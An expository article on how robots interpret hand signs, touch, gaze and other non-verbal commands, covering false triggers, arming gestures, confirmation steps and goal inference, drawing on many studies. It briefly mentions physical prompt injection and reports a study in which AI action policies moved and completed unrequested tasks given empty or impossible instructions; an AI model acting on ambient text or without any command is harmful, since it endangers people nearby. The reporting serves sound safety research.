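# Non-verbal and implicit commands to robots, and how robots can confirm them before acting

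## What a non-verbal or implicit command is

A non-verbal command is a signal that changes what a robot does without anyone speaking, typing or touching a control panel. It may be a hand sign, a push, a glance or a printed marker. Some are also implicit, meaning the robot infers them from behaviour or surroundings that people may not have meant as instructions.

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling along a hospital corridor and a woman in its path raises an open palm. Most people would take that as "stop". She might also be greeting a colleague behind the robot. Before it acts, the robot has to settle four questions:

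1. Was this a command at all?
2. What did it ask for?
3. May this person give that command?
4. Does the command still hold?

The palm example is realistic. In *A Methodological Approach relating the Classification of Gesture*, Nehaniv, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2005) compared a "hello" with a "stop" and found the movements too similar to tell apart on their own. Telling them apart requires knowing the stage of the interaction and what the person is doing at the time, which joint angles don't show.

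The same gesture can stand for different commands, so recognizing it is not always enough to know what the person wants. In *Gesture-Based Robot Control Integrating Mm-wave Radar and Behavior Trees* (2025), an "S" gesture makes a robot arm put an object down in one test and triggers an emergency stop in another. Pointing is even more ambiguous. In *Gesture-Based Controls for Robots*, a US Army Research Laboratory review, Elliott, Hill and Barnes (2016) distinguish pointing at an object, at a particular place and at a general area to search, and the person's arm may look the same each time.

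Whether a command is still in effect often depends on a design choice that the person signalling doesn't know about. On the touch-sensitive arm in *Towards Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction through Embodied Gesture-Driven Control with Woven Tactile Skins* (2025), the motion ends when the person lifts their fingers. In *GIVE* (2026), a system for handing objects to people, an AI model interprets the hand once in each phase of the task, after the pose has stayed steady for one second, and the robot reuses that interpretation for the rest of the phase. A person who changes their mind partway through a phase would need some other safeguard.

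Some robots have no step that checks whether anybody gave a command. Vision-language-action policies are AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motion. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six of them an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed a task that nobody had named, in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Much of this comes from their training, in which every example pairs an instruction with a demonstrated action and none shows the robot holding still. Blocking empty instructions would not be enough, because two of the policies also completed an unintended task in 61% to 73% of episodes when the instruction described something impossible. The study used only one kitchen and ten tasks, all simulated, so the exact rates will probably not carry over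 to real settings. Whatever the rates, text in the instruction slot doesn't prove that anybody gave the robot a command, because it may have come from a conversation nearby.

### Signallers, operators and authority

The *signaller* is whoever gives a signal to the robot. An *operator* is a person entitled to command it, and the woman in the corridor may or may not be one. A *command channel* is any route by which a signal can change what the robot does, including routes its designers never thought of as controls.

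An *explicit command* is a signal somebody gives to instruct the robot, such as an agreed hand sign. The boundary between explicit and implicit commands is blurred. *Invisible Strings* (2026), a study of puppetry and robot behaviour, describes a spectrum from deliberate communication, such as language and pointing, to posture and breath, which people mostly produce without thinking. A robot may have to use one camera to detect signals across this whole range. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (Robinson, Tidd and colleagues, 2023), a review of 310 papers, describes robots that interpret hand gestures as communication and body movements as hints of what a person is about to do.

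*Recognition* means identifying the sign in the sensor data. *Authentication* means checking that the signal comes from the person or device it appears to come from. *Authority* is a person's right to give a particular command in a particular situation. *Confirmation* is an extra step before the robot acts, in which the operator shows that they meant the command.

People who build gesture interfaces tend to report recognition accuracy, but a robot can recognize a gesture correctly and still take the wrong action, in ways a better classifier would not fix. For example, a robot delivering medicine may correctly classify a woman's hand as an open palm when she was only waving. She may have meant "stop" but be a visitor with no right to halt the delivery. Or she may have had the right to stop the robot when she signaled a minute ago, but has since stepped aside.

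Who may give a command also depends on the command. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people with paralysed limbs steer a home robot through electrical signals from their muscles, and a researcher or caregiver can stop the motors by pressing a button on the robot's head. Presumably anyone within reach can press it. This seems sensible, since many more people can be allowed to stop an arm than to move it.

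### Three groups of channels

**Agreed signs** are signals whose meaning people have fixed in advance. Divers, crane crews, traffic officers and soldiers already use them with one another, and a robot can learn the same vocabulary or a simpler one. A soldier who signals "turn left" to a ground robot is using an agreed sign. Elliott and colleagues report that recognition rates have been high for small sets of signs, and that recognition gets harder as the set grows.

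**Behaviour from which the robot infers intent** includes gaze, touch, force, and muscle and brain signals. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) studies a person and a robot who carry an object together and coordinate through the velocities each imposes on it, without explicit signals. It cites Knepper and colleagues, who formally treat implicit communication as the reduction of entropy over a set of possible goals. Entropy measures the robot's uncertainty about the goal as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of goal i. If the person is equally likely to take the load left or right of a pillar, H is 1 bit. If a sideways push shifts the odds to 90:10, H falls to about 0.47 bits. It falls by the same amount whether the person pushed on purpose or stumbled, so the robot can be very sure of the goal even when the person did not mean to give an instruction.

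The grouping is by channel, so it does not exactly match the distinction between explicit and implicit commands. For example, the users with quadriplegia deliberately move their wrist and fingers, so their muscle signals carry explicit commands.

The remaining group is **things in the scene that the robot reads as instructions**. Researchers have built visual languages for underwater robots, such as RoboChat, in which a diver shows the camera a printed marker and the robot looks up the command assigned to it. These markers are structured and reliable to read, but unless the designer adds a further check, they work for whoever holds them. Robots that can read ordinary text face a wider version of this problem called physical prompt injection, in which the robot's AI model wrongly treats text in the surroundings as an instruction.

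### Why people use ambiguous channels

The clearer channels are often unavailable. *Gesture-based Human-Machine Interaction* (Carfì and Mastrogiovanni, 2021) lists cases where noise drowns out speech, where operators have no hands free for a teach pendant (the handheld controller of an industrial robot), and where means other than gestures are very likely to fail, such as underwater. Water severely limits both speech and wireless links (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction*), but divers already know hand signals and need no extra equipment to make them. On land, thick gloves make touchscreens and small buttons awkward, two teams at the same site may have no shared radio, and a bystander who wants a robot to stop has no controller for it.

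A more common argument, that gestures are more natural than keyboards, is only partly right. Carfì and Mastrogiovanni accept it where the movement of a hand maps directly onto the movement of an object. But users have to learn a made-up dictionary of signs like any other interface, and some dictionaries take more learning than others. When Liu and colleagues showed novices each of six diver signs once, the novices reproduced 93.3% of the signs from one vocabulary and 65.0% from another.

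### A taxonomy of gestures

Carfì and Mastrogiovanni define a gesture as a body action that a person performs intentionally to affect an intelligent system's behavior. Formally, it is a trajectory τ(tₛ, tₑ), which consists of the body's joint angles and their velocities and accelerations from a start time tₛ to an end time tₑ. They describe gestures by four characteristics, which apply to the raised palm as follows.

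| Characteristic | Possible values | A raised palm meaning "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Discrete or continuous | Discrete: one sign, one change of state |
| Time | Static or dynamic | Static: the hand holds a pose |
| Focus | The body parts that count | Hand and arm |
| Space | Spatially related or unrelated | Unrelated: the place of the hand does not alter the meaning |

For the software, the most important difference between gestures is their effect on the robot. A discrete gesture as a whole produces one change in the robot's state, like a keystroke, while a continuous gesture produces a change at every instant, like the movement of a mouse. The software must therefore find where a discrete gesture begins and ends and match it against a dictionary. For a continuous gesture, it extracts a feature, such as the position of the hand, and follows it. The difference also affects safety,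 because the robot can accept or reject a discrete command as a single event. An open continuous channel gives it no such opportunity, so an operator who scratches their nose may move the robot's arm.

Every gesture also has a preparation, a stroke and a retraction. Only the stroke carries the meaning, but the camera records all of it.

The word "intentionally" does a lot of work in this definition, because the trajectory contains no intention. Carfì and Mastrogiovanni restrict their analysis to intentional gestures and expect the machine to tell them from the rest. Nehaniv and colleagues start from the movements a robot will actually see in a home or office, and sort them into five classes:

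- irrelevant or manipulative movement, such as swinging the arms while walking or grasping a cup
- side effects of expression, such as the hand movements of someone talking excitedly
- symbolic gestures with a conventional meaning, such as a flat hand for "halt"
- interactional gestures that start, steer or end a joint activity, such as an empty hand held out for an object
- pointing, by hand or by gaze.

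The first two classes cover incidental movement, which a robot should not treat as a command. But one movement can belong to several classes. A forearm held forward with the hand open may be the start of a grasp, a way of indicating an object, a greeting or a request to hand something over. A symbolic or interactional gesture may also be meant for someone else in the room. Nehaniv and colleagues suggest that the robot use the person's current activity, past interactions with that person, the objects and people nearby, and the kind of occasion to interpret a gesture. They call their classification rough and tentative, and they report no recognition rates.

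Researchers define "manipulative gesture" differently. Nehaniv and colleagues use the term for actions such as handling a cup, which the robot should not take as addressed to it. Elliott and colleagues use it for movements that operate a remote device, which are therefore commands.

### False triggers and missed commands

A *false trigger* is an action that the robot starts without a command. A *missed command* is a command that the robot does not carry out. A robot that mistakes "follow me" for "go up" makes both errors.

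Accuracy on a test set of clean, separate gestures reveals little about false triggers, because every item in the set is a real gesture. In use, the robot also sees everything people do between gestures. *OpenZilo* (2026), which describes a smart ring for controlling robots, therefore treats detecting where gestures start and end and avoiding unintended activations as requirements alongside classification accuracy. A camera that checks for a command once a second makes 28,800 checks in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly detects a command in one of every ten thousand checks, the robot will start about three unrequested actions per shift.

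Most recognisers score how well a movement fits a sign and act when the score passes a threshold. Hurried or half-hidden commands score low and some incidental movements score high, so the scores of real commands and incidental movements overlap. Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but makes the recogniser miss more real commands, and lowering it does the reverse.

Liu and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind with an *arming gesture*, a first signal that the robot must recognise before it will accept a second one as a command. They replayed recordings of 93 interactions with an underwater robot. When every recognised task sign became a command at once, the robot missed 12.90% of commands, and false triggers occurred in 35.16% of the 91 intervals between interactions. When a "hold" sign first had to open a five-second window, false triggers fell to 7.69% of intervals, but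 missed commands rose to 30.11%. Of the 16 additional misses, six occurred because the "hold" failed to open the window, one because the window ran out, and nine because the robot accepted a brief misreading as the command, which used up the permission before the real sign appeared. A replay cannot show whether a diver would have noticed the failure and signalled again, so in practice fewer than 30.11% of commands may be lost.

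The trade-off holds for a fixed amount of evidence, but more evidence can ease it. *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction* (2026) tests a module that detects whether a person intends a handover. Without gaze or reaching cues, the module wrongly accepted 95.5% of the movements it should have ignored. Gaze alone reduced this to 31.8%, and both cues together to 13.6%, while mean accuracy rose from 72.7% to 90.0%. These error rates match counts out of 22, so the test may have been small, and 13.6% may represent three errors.

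Where to set the threshold depends on the command. Missing a "stop" can injure someone, while a false "stop" usually just delays the robot by a few seconds, although it can be dangerous for a vehicle on a level crossing. For "start cutting", a false trigger is much worse than a missed command, so a robot that accepts both commands has no reason to require the same evidence for each.

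## How a gesture becomes a robot action

A robot that responds to hand signs runs several programs in sequence. A camera supplies images, one program finds the hand, and another identifies its pose. Later steps discard doubtful results, combine several images, check that the signs form a permitted sequence, look up the matching command and start the motors. A mistake at any step affects how the motors move unless a later step catches it.

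Much of the evidence comes from robots that work with divers. Hand signs are often a diver's only way to communicate, so researchers have had to build systems that handle every step from gesture to robot action and find out which steps fail.

### From the image to a pose

**Image capture** limits every later step. Underwater, bubbles, reflections and suspended particles hide parts of the hand. A bad camera angle can do as much harm. In *Underwater Gesture-Based Human-to-Robot Communication* (Codd-Downey, 2024), a diver pointed at the robot to sign "You", but the software read it as "One" because of the camera's position. Another diver signed "Me" by pointing at their own chest, which hid the finger from view, and the software reported an idle hand.

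The robot also has to keep up with the camera. In *SocioGesture*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a gesture recogniser on a humanoid robot that greets people. With one person in view, the onboard computer needed 25 milliseconds per image, which fits within the 33 milliseconds between images at 30 frames a second. With three people, it needed 42 milliseconds, and the rate fell to 24 frames a second. A safety rule that requires a set number of frames therefore takes longer to satisfy when more people are in view.

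**Finding the hand** is often where underwater systems fail. Islam, Ho and Sattar (2017), in *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Mission Parameters in Underwater Human-Robot Collaboration*, searched the image for skin-coloured regions and compared their outlines with stored hand shapes. Their software decoded all 20 test instructions on land and 24 of 30 underwater, and they attributed the failures mainly to problems finding the hand. Reflections and bubbles caused errors in the search. Sometimes a hand crossed the diver's face or was partly out of the picture, and the software read a "1" as a "0".

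More recent systems use trained models to locate the joints of the hand and body, but they still depend on those joints being visible. The recogniser that Fu and colleagues built works from 53 joints and was right 96.6% of the time on people who were not in its training data. When they masked both hands in the data, accuracy fell to 31.8%. Random guessing among the seven possible signs would score about 14%. They then trained the model on examples with hidden hands and arms, which raised accuracy with both hands masked to 84.9% and added no computing time on the robot. About one answer in seven was still wrong, which matters because "stop" is one of the signs. They hid the joints in software, and a real obstruction could be harder to handle if the joint finder gives a wrong hand position with high confidence.

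**Classifying the pose** means choosing the sign that best fits those measurements. Liu and colleagues' diver system describes a one-handed pose with 63 numbers, compares it with 700 stored examples of each sign, and labels it according to the closest matches. Fu and colleagues instead feed 16 successive frames, about half a second of movement, to a neural network. A system needs several frames to recognize a wave, though one is enough for a raised thumb.

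Classifiers confuse signs that look alike, and people's habits add to the problem. Codd-Downey found that some divers sign "Three" with fingers that make it look like "Ok". Liu and colleagues measured this kind of overlap for each pair of signs *i* and *j*:

V = (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / D

S is the spread of a sign's examples around their average, and D is the squared distance between the two signs' averages. V is therefore large when divers form the signs inconsistently and the two signs are similar. Across the 15 pairs of one-handed signs, pairs with a higher V tended to have more mix-ups (a rank correlation of 0.61). The relationship is loose, but a designer could calculate V from a few recordings and replace the pairs with the highest V before anyone relies on them.

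### Rejecting movements that are not signs

A plain classifier has no "none of these" output, so if a diver adjusts a mask in front of it, it outputs whichever sign fits best, even if the fit is poor. The confidence score may not show that the fit is poor, because in many classifiers the scores of all the signs add up to one, and a high score can simply mean that the other signs fit even worse.

Designers have several ways to let a robot recognize that a movement is not a command. Liu and colleagues' system ignores a hand whose measurements are too far from the stored examples. Fu and colleagues let the robot act only when the confidence score exceeds a fixed threshold. They also trained their model on examples of people who were idle or scratching their heads, and included head-scratching because it resembles holding a phone. The robot saves uncertain clips for people to check and for later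 training.

*Gesture-based Human-robot Interaction for Field Programmable Autonomous Underwater Robots* (Xu, 2017) describes a simpler method, leaving some signs without a meaning so that the robot does nothing if a stray hand shape matches one of them. Xu's classifier recognized 50 signs. He tried eight tasks ten times each in three conditions. When every sign had a meaning, 15 of the 80 attempts failed. When ten signs had no meaning, one of 80 failed, and leaving more than 40 without a meaning gave the same result. The classifier was more than 99.6% accurate on separate test images, but this accuracy did not predict the failure rate in the first condition.

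Some high recognition scores come from tests that leave out the movements between signals. In *Interpretable Multimodal Gesture Recognition for Drone and Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, Baek, Singh and colleagues (2026) used watches and gloves to recognize 20 signals modelled on those of aircraft marshallers. They report an F1 score of 95.4%, or 93.6% for people the model had not trained on. F1 combines false and missed recognitions. But they cut the recordings into three-second windows and kept only those mostly filled by a single signal. They leave continuous streams to future work.

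A system can mistake a resting hand for a gesture. *TouchScribe* (2026), which describes objects to people as they explore them by hand, sometimes started a new description for this reason. An unwanted description is a nuisance, but a robot arm that made the same mistake could start moving beside the person's hand.

### Combining frames over time

If a camera takes 30 frames a second while no one is making a sign, and the recogniser wrongly reports a sign in 0.1% of those frames, it will make 30 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 108 false detections an hour, or nearly two a minute. A robot that acted on single frames would therefore be unusable.

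The usual remedy is to act only when several frames in a row produce the same result. Nine frames take 0.3 seconds. If errors were independent, the chance of nine wrong frames in a row would be 0.001⁹, or 10⁻²⁷, and the robot would make one such mistake in roughly 10²² hours. That estimate is not credible because errors in consecutive frames are not independent.

The errors are correlated because successive frames show nearly the same hand. Xu photographed an operator closing an open palm into a fist and captured several half-formed shapes in between. If one of these shapes looks like a sign, it will probably still look like one in the next frame, 33 milliseconds later. A resting hand can keep a misleading shape for minutes.

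It is more realistic to count episodes than frames. If a misleading pose occurs λ times an hour and lasts D frames, a rule that requires n frames in a row lets through

λ × P(D ≥ n)

false commands an hour, where P is the probability that an episode lasts long enough. Suppose the 108 false frames in the example come from nine episodes of 12 frames each. The nine-frame rule then lets through all nine episodes, and a 13-frame rule blocks them all. Real episodes vary in length, so a designer has to measure how long they last. The error rate per frame doesn't reveal it.

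Islam and colleagues required the same gesture to be detected in 15 consecutive frames. They called a wrong instruction "highly unlikely" because the same error would have to occur 15 times in a row. Their own failed cases make this doubtful, since a half-hidden hand that causes "1" to be misread as "0" can stay half-hidden for as long as the diver holds the sign.

Requiring a sign to be held longer also rejects real signs that people make quickly. The divers Codd-Downey recorded held a sign for 1.4 seconds on average, which is 21 frames at his camera's 15 frames a second. A 15-frame requirement would take up one second of that at his camera's rate but half a second at 30 frames a second, so it would be safer to state such rules in seconds.

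Requiring an unbroken run of frames is also fragile, because one misread frame restarts the count. If the recogniser reads each frame of a real sign correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, all nine frames in a run would be correct only 63% of the time, but at least seven would be correct 99% of the time. Xu therefore counts how often each sign appears within a short interval and accepts it once the count passes a threshold. His method tolerates a dropped frame, but it also accepts a misleading pose that lasts long enough, and it still delays every command.

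### Grammar, mapping and execution

A single sign may be enough for "stop", but "take a photograph three metres down" needs a sequence of signs. Divers commanded early diver robots with printed markers, which meant carrying a thick book of markers and searching it for the right one while working. The CADDIAN language, from a European project called CADDY, replaced the markers with hand signs, many of which divers already used.

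CADDIAN has a **grammar**, a set of rules for valid sequences. *A Novel Gesture-Based Language for Underwater Human–Robot Interaction* (Chiarella, Bibuli and colleagues, 2018) describes how one sign opens a message and another closes it. To send the robot up one metre, the diver signs "open", "up", "one" and "close", with a further sign to mark the end of the number. The software collects signs until it sees a closing one, then checks the whole phrase. *Robust Gesture-Based Communication for Underwater Human-Robot Interaction* (Gomez Chavez, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a command this syntax checker rejects, "Do a map and go down", which leaves out the size of the map and the distance to descend. The checker accepts "Do a map of 10 by 12 metres and go down 1 metre".

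The extra signs give people more chances to make mistakes. When Chiarella and colleagues had people practise the language on dry land, the most common mistake was leaving out the sign that ends a number, which happened seven times. People also signed "close" instead of "one" four times, and "one" instead of "close" five times. The grammar can catch mistakes like these, because "up" with no distance is not a valid phrase and a message without a closing sign never finishes.

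A grammar check cannot catch a mistake that produces another valid phrase, such as reading "left" as "right". In Islam and colleagues' system, a diver can set a task's duration in seconds, digit by digit. If the software reads the "1" in "10" as "0", ten seconds could become zero, and the command would still satisfy every rule.

The next step is **mapping** the phrase to a command, usually with a lookup table. Xu lets divers write their own tables and switch between them during a dive, so that a few signs can cover many commands. In his example, the same sign means "forward" in one table and "up" in the other. If the diver loses track of which table is active, the robot can recognize the sign correctly and still move in a direction the diver didn't intend. The mapping must also specify whose left and right a command refers to, since these are reversed when the diver and robot face each other,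 and Liu and colleagues chose the diver's.

**Execution** can fail even when every earlier stage has worked. In *OpenZilo*, a study of a ring for controlling robots, ten people gave five simple commands by gesture, and the robot completed 88.8% of them. The recogniser correctly identified a higher percentage, so some commands failed at a later stage. The wearer may not be able to tell a misread gesture from a refusal by the task rules, a dropped radio message or a failed movement, because in each case the robot doesn't do what they wanted. *OpenZilo* keeps a time-stamped log of each stage so that researchers can tell these failures apart. It also times a "stop" command until the robot is standing still, which matters more to someone in its path than when the software recognised the gesture.

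### An arming gesture in the pool

Liu and colleagues tracked commands from gesture to action on an underwater robot. Two divers gave it 56 commands in a swimming pool. In a laboratory, people outside a tank gave the submerged robot another 37. Each command consisted of the arming gesture, called "Hold", and one task sign, so the 93 commands contained 186 signs.

The recogniser identified 160 of the 186, or 86.0%. It got 100 of 112 right in the pool and 60 of 74 at the tank. The same method had got about 98% right on stored hand measurements.

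The software recognized one of the seven signs, "surfacing top", much less often than the rest, in only one of nine attempts. This sign sends the robot to the surface to take off and requires both hands, while the sign for plain "surfacing" is one raised thumb. Divers often raised one thumb before the other, and in seven of the nine attempts the software's first result was "surfacing". In those frames the diver was in fact showing the sign for "surfacing", so a better classifier for single images would not help. The designer could choose a sign that divers can make without first showing another one, or make the robot wait to see whether a second hand appears.

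Liu and colleagues used these recordings for the replays described earlier. The table adds a third rule to the two already compared.

| Rule | Missed commands | Intervals with a false trigger | Interactions with a wrong command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every task sign | 12.90% (12 of 93) | 35.16% (32 of 91) | Not reported |
| Require "Hold" first | 30.11% (28 of 93) | 7.69% (7 of 91) | 21.51% (20 of 93) |
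| Require "Hold" first, and 0.3 seconds of "surfacing" | 22.58% (21 of 93) | Not reported | 11.83% (11 of 93) |

The arming gesture came with 16 extra misses. In nine of them, the software wrongly detected "surfacing" for a moment just after "Hold", before the diver had made the intended sign, and this used up the permission.

Misreading the arming gesture does more damage than misreading any other sign. If the software misses "Hold", the robot will ignore the next sign, even a clear one. If the software detects a "Hold" that nobody made, the robot accepts commands for five seconds. The recogniser could process 42 frames a second, so it has about 210 frames in which it can mistake a passing hand shape for a command. False "Holds" during changes of pose were the main cause of the seven remaining false triggers.

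The accuracy figures for "Hold" do not show this weakness. The software never classified any of the other signs among the 186 deliberate ones as "Hold", so "Hold" has a perfect precision score. That score excludes the false "Holds" that occurred between deliberate signs. An arming gesture should therefore be a shape that hands rarely pass through by accident, and the designer needs recordings of ordinary movement to check this.

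To deal with the brief "surfacing" errors, Liu and colleagues added a *hold time*, a minimum period for which the software must keep recognizing a sign before it acts. They set it to 0.3 seconds for "surfacing" only. This removed all nine errors and let the intended commands through, but it also rejected two real "surfacing" signs that were too short. Missed commands therefore fell from 28 to 21. The "surfacing" commands that still worked took about 0.39 seconds longer on average.

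They also tried other hold times. With no hold time, the robot wrongly surfaced in 17.46% of the interactions that called for something else. At 0.3 seconds this fell to 3.17%. Longer times brought no further improvement, and the robot missed more real commands. The success rate for "surfacing" fell from 73.33% at 0.3 seconds to 63.33% at 0.4 seconds, a difference of three of the 30 commands.

Even with the hold time, the robot missed more commands with an arming gesture than without one. This comparison is somewhat biased against the arming gesture, because Liu and colleagues count a command as missed only if it never appears during the interaction. When every sign triggers an action, a robot that surfaces by mistake and then obeys the intended sign still counts as a success. If the robot is near a diver's head, the mistaken movement may matter more than the eventual success.

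These results come from only two divers in the pool and from people at the tank who did not have to sign underwater. The replays also do not show how divers would have reacted to each rule. Liu and colleagues tested the 0.3-second hold time on the same recordings whose errors prompted it, so it may suit other divers less well. Broader data exist for the recognition step from Kvasić and Orbaugh Antillon (2025), who recorded nearly 900 gestures by ten divers, five in a pool and five at sea, at distances of one to three metres. A live trial with more divers would be more informative about the arming rule than another replay.

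### Read-back

A diver who means "right" but signs "left" may hold the wrong sign steady. A required hold time will not catch this mistake, because it only checks that the recogniser's output stays the same for long enough. Read-back, in which the robot shows the command it understood and waits for approval, checks the command against what the operator intended. It can also catch recognition errors, provided the operator looks at the display.

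In CADDIAN, if the robot fails to recognize a sign, it shows an error and the diver repeats that sign. If the phrase as a whole makes no sense, the robot discards it and the diver starts again. Chiarella and colleagues point out a subtler case that only the diver can notice, in which the phrase is valid but is not what the diver wanted.

CADDIAN's software stores the valid commands and does not start the mission until the diver gives final approval. A waterproof tablet on the robot shows the diver what the software has recognized. Gomez Chavez and colleagues describe using the system for a bridge inspection in Bremen, but they do not report how often divers rejected a command at the approval stage or approved a wrong one.

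Some later systems left out this step. In Islam and colleagues' system, divers ended each instruction with a "GO" sign, which did not confirm that the robot had understood. Xu's robot had no screen, and its operators had to practise beforehand to get used to how quickly it accepted signs.

Codd-Downey and Jenkin brought approval back and added feedback on individual signs. Liu and colleagues cite the pair's 2025 paper as an example of a robot confirming both each gesture and the whole sequence before it acts. Codd-Downey's dissertation describes the process on Milton, a robot with a five-inch screen above its cameras. The screen shows the diver the live picture and the name of the sign the software currently detects. Once the software has detected the same sign in enough frames, the name appears in magenta and the diver can move on. The completed phrase appears in green if it begins with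 "You" and ends with "Ok", and otherwise in red. After a green phrase, Milton waits for the diver to sign "You Ok" before acting.

The diver approves a command by signing "You Ok", and the robot does not carry out a phrase without this approval. "You Ok" is short, the software recognizes it well, and divers have little other use for it with a robot. A thumbs-up already means "go up" to divers, and "You Up Ok" can signal the end of a dive. There is no sign for "no", so if the phrase on the screen is wrong, the diver signs the intended phrase again.

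Feedback on each sign was more useful than asking divers to slow down. In an earlier test, Codd-Downey had a diver hold every sign for a count of five and pause for another five before the next. A phrase of five signs then took 45 seconds instead of 10.7, and the software still got only half the test phrases right. Most of the failures came from a single sign that the diver formed differently from the examples the model had learned, so holding it longer did not help. When the screen showed the recognized sign, a diver who saw "Stop" while signing "Left" could adjust the hand until "Left" appeared. Codd-Downey reports that signing with this feedback was about ten times faster than with the fixed count.

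In the final pool test, one diver signed 21 phrases after five practice attempts, and the software recognized 14 of them the first time. In three of the seven failures, the software misread "Left", and in the other four it counted one "take picture" sign as two. It recognized all eight phrases that contained neither sign.

Codd-Downey estimates that the failure rate would fall from 35% to 12% after a second attempt and to 4% after a third. He multiplies 35% by itself, which assumes that the attempts are independent. But three of the diver's first four phrases with "Left" failed, so a diver who needs that sign may need more attempts than the estimate suggests, at least until they learn to form it in a way the software recognizes.

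The test measured how often the software understood a phrase, but not how often the final approval step ("You Ok") stopped a wrong action or how often a busy diver approved a phrase without reading it. The diver had appeared in the training recordings, which probably improved the results. The approval passes through the same camera and recogniser as the command, so one fault could affect both.

Approving every command also takes the diver's time and attention, even for harmless commands such as taking a picture. Codd-Downey's design does not check whether the diver who signs "You Ok" is the one who gave the command.

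## Commands inferred from gaze, touch, force and brain signals

When a person glances at a cup, leans on a robot's arm or notices it reaching for the wrong box, the robot has to infer a goal that would explain the behaviour before it can respond. These behaviours have no meaning fixed in advance, unlike a diver's sign for "up".

### The standard model of goal inference

Suppose a robot arm is helping someone at a table, and the person's hand starts to move. The robot has a list of goals the person might have. For each goal, it calculates how well the movement would serve that goal, and combines the result with how likely the goal was beforehand:

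P(g | u) ∝ P(g) × exp(−βC(u; g))

- *g* is a possible goal, such as wanting the cup.
- *u* is the behaviour the robot observed, such as a hand's path, a glance or a push.
- *P(g)* is the prior, the probability of the goal before the robot saw the behaviour.
- *C(u; g)* is the cost of the behaviour for someone with that goal. A straight reach towards the cup costs little if the person wants the cup, and a detour costs more.
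- *β* sets how closely the robot expects behaviour to follow goals. At β = 0 it treats people as acting at random and learns nothing from them. A very large β treats them as near-perfect.
- *P(g | u)* is the probability of the goal given the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot divides each result by their total to make them add up to one.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a fuller version, which also divides each goal's term by a sum over everything the person could have done instead. The short version gives the same answer when that sum is equal for every goal.

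Suppose the cup and the plate are equally likely before the hand moves, the movement has a cost of 1 for the cup and 2 for the plate, and β is 1. The weights are then exp(−1) = 0.368 for the cup and exp(−2) = 0.135 for the plate. Dividing each by their total of 0.503 gives 73% for the cup and 27% for the plate. With β set to 3, the same movement would give 95% for the cup, so the designer's choice of β can account for much of the robot's certainty.

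Suppose the person wants a bowl that is not on the robot's list. The costs for the cup and the plate are unchanged, so the robot still reports 73% for the cup. The table shows the probabilities it would have calculated with the bowl on its list, if the movement suits the bowl perfectly and all three goals are equally likely beforehand.

| Goal | Cost | exp(−cost) | Robot knows two goals | Robot knows all three |
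|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 0.368 | 73% | 24% |
| Plate | 2 | 0.135 | 27% | 9% |
| Bowl | 0 | 1.000 | Not on the list | 67% |

The robot would still report 73% if the costs were 11 and 12, a terrible fit for both objects, because only the difference between the costs counts. More observations can make the robot more confident in the wrong object. If the person keeps reaching for the bowl with movements that each have a cost of 1 for the cup and 2 for the plate, the robot's confidence in the cup rises to 88% after two movements and 95% after three.

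A designer can add a "none of these" option with a fixed cost. If that cost is 3, the option gets almost all the probability when the listed goals cost 11 and 12. But it gets only 9% when they cost 1 and 2, so it would not help the person reaching for the bowl. The option detects an unlisted goal only when the person's behaviour fits every listed goal badly.

### Gaze and the Midas touch

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so gaze is useful evidence of what they want. But they also look at things just to see them. Robert Jacob, who studied eye-controlled computer displays, named this the "Midas touch" problem in *What You Look At Is What You Get* (1990). If looking at something selects it, the user cannot look anywhere without issuing a command, just as King Midas could not touch anything without turning it to gold.

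In the model, a glance at the cup fits the goals "wants the cup" and "is checking whether the cup is full" equally well, but a robot built to fetch things may not have the second in its list of possible goals.

A common remedy is to require the person to look at an object for a minimum time, called the dwell time. This works like the hold time for hand signs and has a similar weakness. It filters out passing glances, but people also stare at things that worry them, such as a pan about to boil over. Jacob accepted very short dwell times where a wrong selection did no harm because the next one replaced it at once. That condition is easy to meet on a screen, but a robot that has already picked up the pan may not be able to undo its action as easily.

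In the 2026 handover study described earlier, adding gaze removed about two-thirds of the false handovers, and adding reaching cues removed more than half of the rest. Looking and reaching together are better evidence than looking alone, because people look at many things they never reach for.

A robot can also use a person's gaze to identify the object and wait for a different signal before acting. For example, a person looks at a cup and presses a button, and the robot fetches the cup. This largely avoids the Midas touch, because looking alone no longer triggers an action, but the person needs a free hand or another way to signal.

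### Touch commands on a robot's skin

Some touch commands are simpler because the robot does not have to infer a goal. In the 2025 study of a woven tactile skin, a touch-sensitive fabric is wrapped around the end of a robot arm, and each of 14 finger gestures has a fixed meaning. A one-finger swipe moves the arm up, down or sideways, and a two-finger swipe rotates it. These commands are explicit, but the robot still has to distinguish them from accidental contact.

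The fabric has 100 sensing points in a ten-by-ten grid, read 200 times a second. The recogniser takes 30 readings at a time, or 150 milliseconds of contact, and assigns them to one of the 14 gestures or to a fifteenth class for everything else. The robot acts only after a gesture has lasted at least 0.1 seconds, so it ignores a brief knock. A person who steadies themselves against the arm will probably touch it for longer than that, and the robot will then ignore the contact only if the recogniser puts it in the fifteenth class.

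The designers chose a five-finger pinch, which people are unlikely to make by accident, for the commands that send the arm back to its starting or home position. Pushing the robot's skin with one finger moves the arm backwards, so a person who pokes the robot to move it away would tend to succeed without knowing any of the gestures.

Three novices and three experts used the skin, a keyboard and the manufacturer's handheld controller to move objects and pour water, repeating each task ten times. Novices took an average of 85.4 seconds to move an object with the skin, 146.7 with the keyboard and 182.7 with the controller. They needed 12 commands with the skin and 32 with the keyboard. Across both tasks and both groups, the skin reduced completion times by 23% to 57%.

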